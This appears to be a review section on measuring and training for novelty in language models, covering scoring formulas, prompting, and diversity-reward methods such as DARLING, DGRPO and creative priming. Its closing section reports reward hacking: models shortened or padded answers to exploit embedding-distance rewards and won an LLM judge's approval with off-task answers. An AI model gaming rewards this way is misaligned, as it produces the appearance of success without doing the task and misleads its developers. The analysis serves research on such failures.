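A persistent trade-off doesn't justify that doubt. Suppose a small model gets each link right 95% of the time. Its three-link paths will be valid 86% of the time and its ten-link paths 60%, so it is less reliable on longer, more novel paths. If a larger model gets 99% of links right, its ten-link paths will be valid 90% of the time. The larger model still does worse on long paths than on short ones, but it is more reliable at ten links than the small model is at three.

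### Trade-offs in ratings and in the scoring

Ratings of people's and models' ideas also show a trade-off between novelty and utility. *CreativityNeuro* (2026), which presents a way of editing a model's parameters to make its ideas more varied, used the Alternative Uses Task. Before any editing, utility ratings correlated at −0.49 with originality and −0.64 with surprise. Editing the model lowered the utility of its answers, which the paper describes as an expected by-product of steering it towards novelty.

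With a correlation of −0.49, many answers can still be both original and useful. If the ratings follow bell curves, about one answer in six is above average on both, compared with one in four if the two were unrelated. The paper also measured how much of the space of possible ratings the answers covered, a score that rises when answers improve on one rating without losing on the others. This score was 15.2% higher after editing, but a difference that size could easily be chance (p = 0.18).

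A scoring method can create a trade-off by itself. In the test in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, models must give words that relate to a cue but differ from one another, and words that are all close to the cue can't be very far apart. If seven words each have a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the cue and have nothing else in common, their similarity to one another is 0.04 and the list scores 96 for novelty. If their similarity to the cue is 0.5, the score drops to 75. Part of the basic models' lead in novelty over the advanced ones therefore comes from this geometric constraint.

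### One score for quality and unseen phrases

Padmakumar and colleagues combined the two halves of creativity in one number. They use "originality" for the share of a text's n-grams that are missing from the model's training data, and "novelty" for a combination of originality and quality. A text can therefore be very original in their sense and have low novelty. GPT-4o rates the quality, which they rescale to run from 0 to 1, and they take the harmonic mean:

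novelty = 2 × quality × originality / (quality + originality)

One of the study's tasks asks for a way to solve a practical problem with everyday objects. The human solutions had an average quality of 0.908, and 0.601 of their 5-grams were unseen. The harmonic mean of these two numbers is 2 × 0.908 × 0.601 / 1.509, or about 0.72, close to the 0.728 that the study reports. An ordinary average would be 0.75, so the choice hardly matters for good texts. But the harmonic mean, like multiplication, gives gibberish a low score. A text with an originality of 1 and a quality of 0.05 gets 0.10, compared with 0.53 from an ordinary average.

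The researchers combine quality and originality into a novelty score for each output and then average those scores, which can give a very different result from combining the averages. The base model OLMo 7B wrote lines of poetry with an average quality of 0.394 and an average originality of 0.413. Combining those averages would give 0.40, but the average novelty was only 0.258, so many lines must have scored much higher on one measure than on the other.

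The score also depends on the phrase length. The same human solutions score 0.505 with four-token phrases and 0.856 with six-token phrases. At longer lengths nearly every phrase is unseen, so the score mostly reflects quality as judged by GPT-4o. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.53 to 0.62, depending on the task.

### Temperature, prompts and better models

Padmakumar and colleagues had OLMo 7B answer 250 prompts for each of three tasks at temperatures from 0.5 to 2. Originality kept rising with temperature. The combined score also rose at first, but fell once the model's writing deteriorated faster than its phrases became rarer. The best temperature was different for each task.

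They then tried two ways of prompting the post-trained version of the model for novelty. The first was a prompt that explained what they meant by novel output and asked for it. The second, denial prompting, ran for three rounds. After each round, GPT-4o listed the ideas in the answer, such as themes or literary devices, and the next prompt told the model not to reuse them.

| | Story endings | Lines of poetry | Practical problems |
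|---|---|---|---|
| Quality with an ordinary prompt | 0.852 | 0.617 | 0.620 |
| Quality when asked for novelty | 0.780 | 0.591 | 0.548 |
| Quality with denial prompting | 0.738 | 0.591 | 0.555 |
| Unseen 6-grams with an ordinary prompt | 0.680 | 0.866 | 0.781 |
| Unseen 6-grams when asked for novelty | 0.694 | 0.896 | 0.774 |
| Unseen 6-grams with denial prompting | 0.730 | 0.899 | 0.780 |

The stories and poems became slightly more original and somewhat worse. The practical solutions became worse without becoming more original.

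Giving the base model five examples from the most novel tenth of a held-out set raised the quality of its poems from 0.394 to 0.409 and of its practical solutions from 0.458 to 0.480, and made both more original. The gains are small, but they don't fit the researchers' summary that prompting methods trade quality against originality.

Larger models generally did better on the combined score, mostly because their quality was higher. Between OLMo's 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, quality rose from 0.614 to 0.766 for stories and from 0.278 to 0.458 for practical problems. Poetry was the only task where the gain came from more original phrasing. The pattern was weaker for Pythia, whose larger model wrote worse stories than the smaller one.

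Post-training, which had made OLMo 7B's phrasing more original, also raised the quality of its output on all three tasks. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output*, a later version of the same study, adds a 32-billion-parameter OLMo and the OLMo 2 family. It confirms that scale and post-training help, mainly by raising quality. OLMo 2 7B also beat the original OLMo 7B, but because its output was more original. Prompts and examples had a much smaller effect. Presumably a stronger model has more good options among its less likely words, so it loses less quality when it moves away from the obvious answer.

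### Rewarding answers for being different

Developers can also train for novelty directly, usually with a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and a program gives each a reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards for the group more likely and the others less likely.

DARLING, a method from 2025, multiplies an answer's quality by the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it. A reward model, trained to predict human preferences, scores the quality, and a classifier sorts the answers by meaning. Suppose eight answers to the prompt about time are five rivers, two thieves and a dumbwaiter, with quality scores of 0.9 for each river, 0.8 for each thief and 0.5 for the dumbwaiter.

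| Answer | Quality | Share of the others that differ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| River (five answers) | 0.9 | 3 of 7 | 0.39 |
| Thief (two answers) | 0.8 | 6 of 7 | 0.69 |
| Dumbwaiter (one answer) | 0.5 | 7 of 7 | 0.50 |

The average reward is 0.475, so training makes rivers less common, thieves much more common and dumbwaiters slightly more common.

Albalak and colleagues compared DARLING with their own variant, Diversified GRPO (DGRPO), which uses an answer's average embedding distance from the rest of its group instead of a classifier. They also trained versions of both methods with a third factor, deviation, which is the answer's distance from eight answers the model gave before training.

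### Training a model to write hints

Albalak and colleagues' own method, creative priming, leaves the model that answers the user unchanged. A second model, the priming model, reads the prompt and writes a short hint, which the first model receives along with the prompt. For a prompt about a time traveller's first impression of a new era, the priming model suggested in one hint focusing on a single object that shouldn't exist in that era. The first model then described a carved obsidian tablet with strands of glowing metal in its cracks. Without a hint, it had described a shimmering sky with floating platforms.

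During training, the priming model writes eight hints for each prompt, and the answering model gives eight answers to each hint. A hint's reward is the product of six scores between 0 and 1. Three of them measure whether the answers are good and far from the model's old ones, whether they differ from one another, and whether they differ from the answers to other hints. The other three are an LLM judge's rating of the hint, how much the hint differs from other hints for the same prompt, and how much it differs from hints for other prompts.

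The tests used small Qwen3-8B models, which gave 64 answers to each of the 100 prompts in *NoveltyBench*. An answer counted as good if its quality was at least the average of the model's ordinary answers to that prompt, and as new if its embedding distance from each of 64 ordinary answers was more than 0.2. All three trained methods in the table included the deviation factor.

| | Quality out of 100 | Distinct answers of 64 | Distinct answers that were also good and new |
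|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 90.5 | 18.1 | None, by definition |
| DGRPO | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Training for novelty lowered quality in every case, by 2 to 13 points. Without the deviation factor, the final counts were 6.0 for DGRPO, 1.8 for DARLING and 16.1 for priming.

The loss disappeared when the researchers used the trained priming model to write hints for stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's distinct answers rose from 2.8 to 28.5, and its quality score from 90.2 to 94.3. Quality also rose for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-nano. This is the best evidence that a model can become more varied without getting worse. However, surprise was one of the LLM judge's six standard criteria for quality, so part of the gain may be novelty counted twice.

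Verbalized sampling is a cheaper method that prompts a model to give several answers with their estimated probabilities and to choose unlikely ones. Among the same four models, it lowered quality from 90.6 to 83.2 for GPT-5-nano and from 89.7 to 85.2 for GPT-5.4, but hardly changed it for the two Claude models. Combining verbalized sampling with priming gave more answers that were good, new and distinct than either method alone.

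### The creative paradox

Albalak and colleagues explain their results with what they call the creative paradox. Training makes a successful answer more likely to recur, but a repeated answer is no longer new to the model. Learning from creative successes would therefore make a model less creative. They think priming avoids this because the priming model gets a reward only for hints that lead to good answers, never for repeating an answer.

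The paradox is real for some rewards. "Time is a thief" is far from the model's old river answers however often the model repeats it, so the deviation factor keeps rewarding it. But a reward for differing from the rest of the group shrinks as an answer becomes common, so if the thief metaphor became as common as the river metaphor was, its reward would be just as small. Priming has its own paradox, because training makes successful hints more likely to recur. The researchers evidently expected this, since two of the six scores reward hints for being different.

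To test their explanation, Albalak and colleagues trained DGRPO with larger groups. If the paradox holds, reinforcing more successes should eventually stop helping. The number of good, new and distinct answers was 7.6 with groups of 8, 7.9 with 16, 15.3 with 32 and 9.7 with 64. The drop at 64 fits the prediction, but it also fits an ordinary failure of reinforcement learning, in which a model gets better at earning the reward and worse at the task. With groups of 64, the answers were furthest from the old ones and lowest in quality. The researchers report one result per group size, so some of the rise and fall could be due to chance.

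The main comparison gives priming several advantages. Priming was trained with 64 answers per prompt, while the main DGRPO and DARLING runs used groups of eight. Only priming's reward included an LLM judge's score for the hints. At test time, priming gives the answering model 64 different hints, while the other methods answer the same prompt 64 times, so we should expect priming's answers to vary more. Even hints from an untrained model raised the number of distinct answers from 18.1 to 20.0, with no loss of quality. However, DARLING trained for ten passes through the data, and priming for two.

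The comparison also lacks a useful baseline, because it measures ordinary answers against themselves, which gives them a score of zero. A fresh batch of 64 ordinary answers would probably include a few that were good and far from the first batch, but we don't know how many of the 22.8 to subtract for that.

The results do show that separating hint writing from answering can help. Even the DGRPO and DARLING models, which had no training in writing hints, wrote better ones for the unchanged model than the untrained model did. A model that only answers prompts also can't learn to write worse answers to increase distance. But a cliché such as "time is a thief" could still pass the test for newness.

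### What each reward invites

Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including behavior the designers didn't intend. A reward for unseen phrases would encourage odd names and reworded old stories, and a fluent paraphrase might still score well on quality.

Models have already exploited embedding distance. DGRPO learned to write very short answers, which cut the average length from 261 tokens to 23. Asked for the coolest unsolved problem, it once replied "primes + even numbers = infinity." That answer was far from the model's usual ones and scored 11 out of 100 for quality. Short answers aren't always worse, though. Asked to name one UFC fighter, DGRPO gave a name and a nickname, which is arguably better than a paragraph.

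DARLING, by contrast, lengthened answers to 410 tokens on average, and 86% of them contained a list, compared with 43% of ordinary answers. Its use of small words such as "the" and "of" also changed the most. Because these words reflect style more than subject, Albalak and colleagues conclude that much of its distance came from style. Priming changed the use of small words least, but it shortened answers to 141 tokens and lengthened their sentences.

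DGRPO may have lost quality because its reward multiplies distance by a quality factor that levels off, σ(q + 5), where q is the quality score and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An answer with a score of 0 gets a factor of 0.993, and a much better one with a score of 5 gets 0.99995. Raising the score from 0 to 5 would therefore increase the reward by less than 1%, while doubling the distance would double it. This would also explain why squaring the quality factor didn't help, since its square is also close to 1. DARLING uses the reward model's score directly, so better answers always get a higher reward, and its quality fell much less.

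Models can also exploit a judge's preferences. When asked for the time traveller's first impression, the DARLING model wrote a numbered analysis with survival rates and cost estimates for replanting hillsides. The judge gave it 98 out of 100, the same score as the ordinary descriptive answer. A reader who had asked for a scene might well have scored the analysis lower.

The way a judge scores can also make the output bland. In one version of priming, the judge took points off hints for specific faults but gave no credit for good ideas. Without the deviation factor, the priming model learned to write safe hints, and the number of good, new and distinct answers fell from 16.1 to 10.4. Adding the deviation factor almost eliminated the difference between the two judges.

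These weaknesses matter more when the judge is a poor substitute for people. In the study that scored conference papers, Lu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.159 between an LLM judge's ratings and those of human reviewers. A model trained to score well with such a judge would mostly learn preferences that the reviewers don't share. Albalak and colleagues used models for every score in their comparison, including quality, so it is unknown whether people would find the hinted answers better or more original than the ordinary ones.
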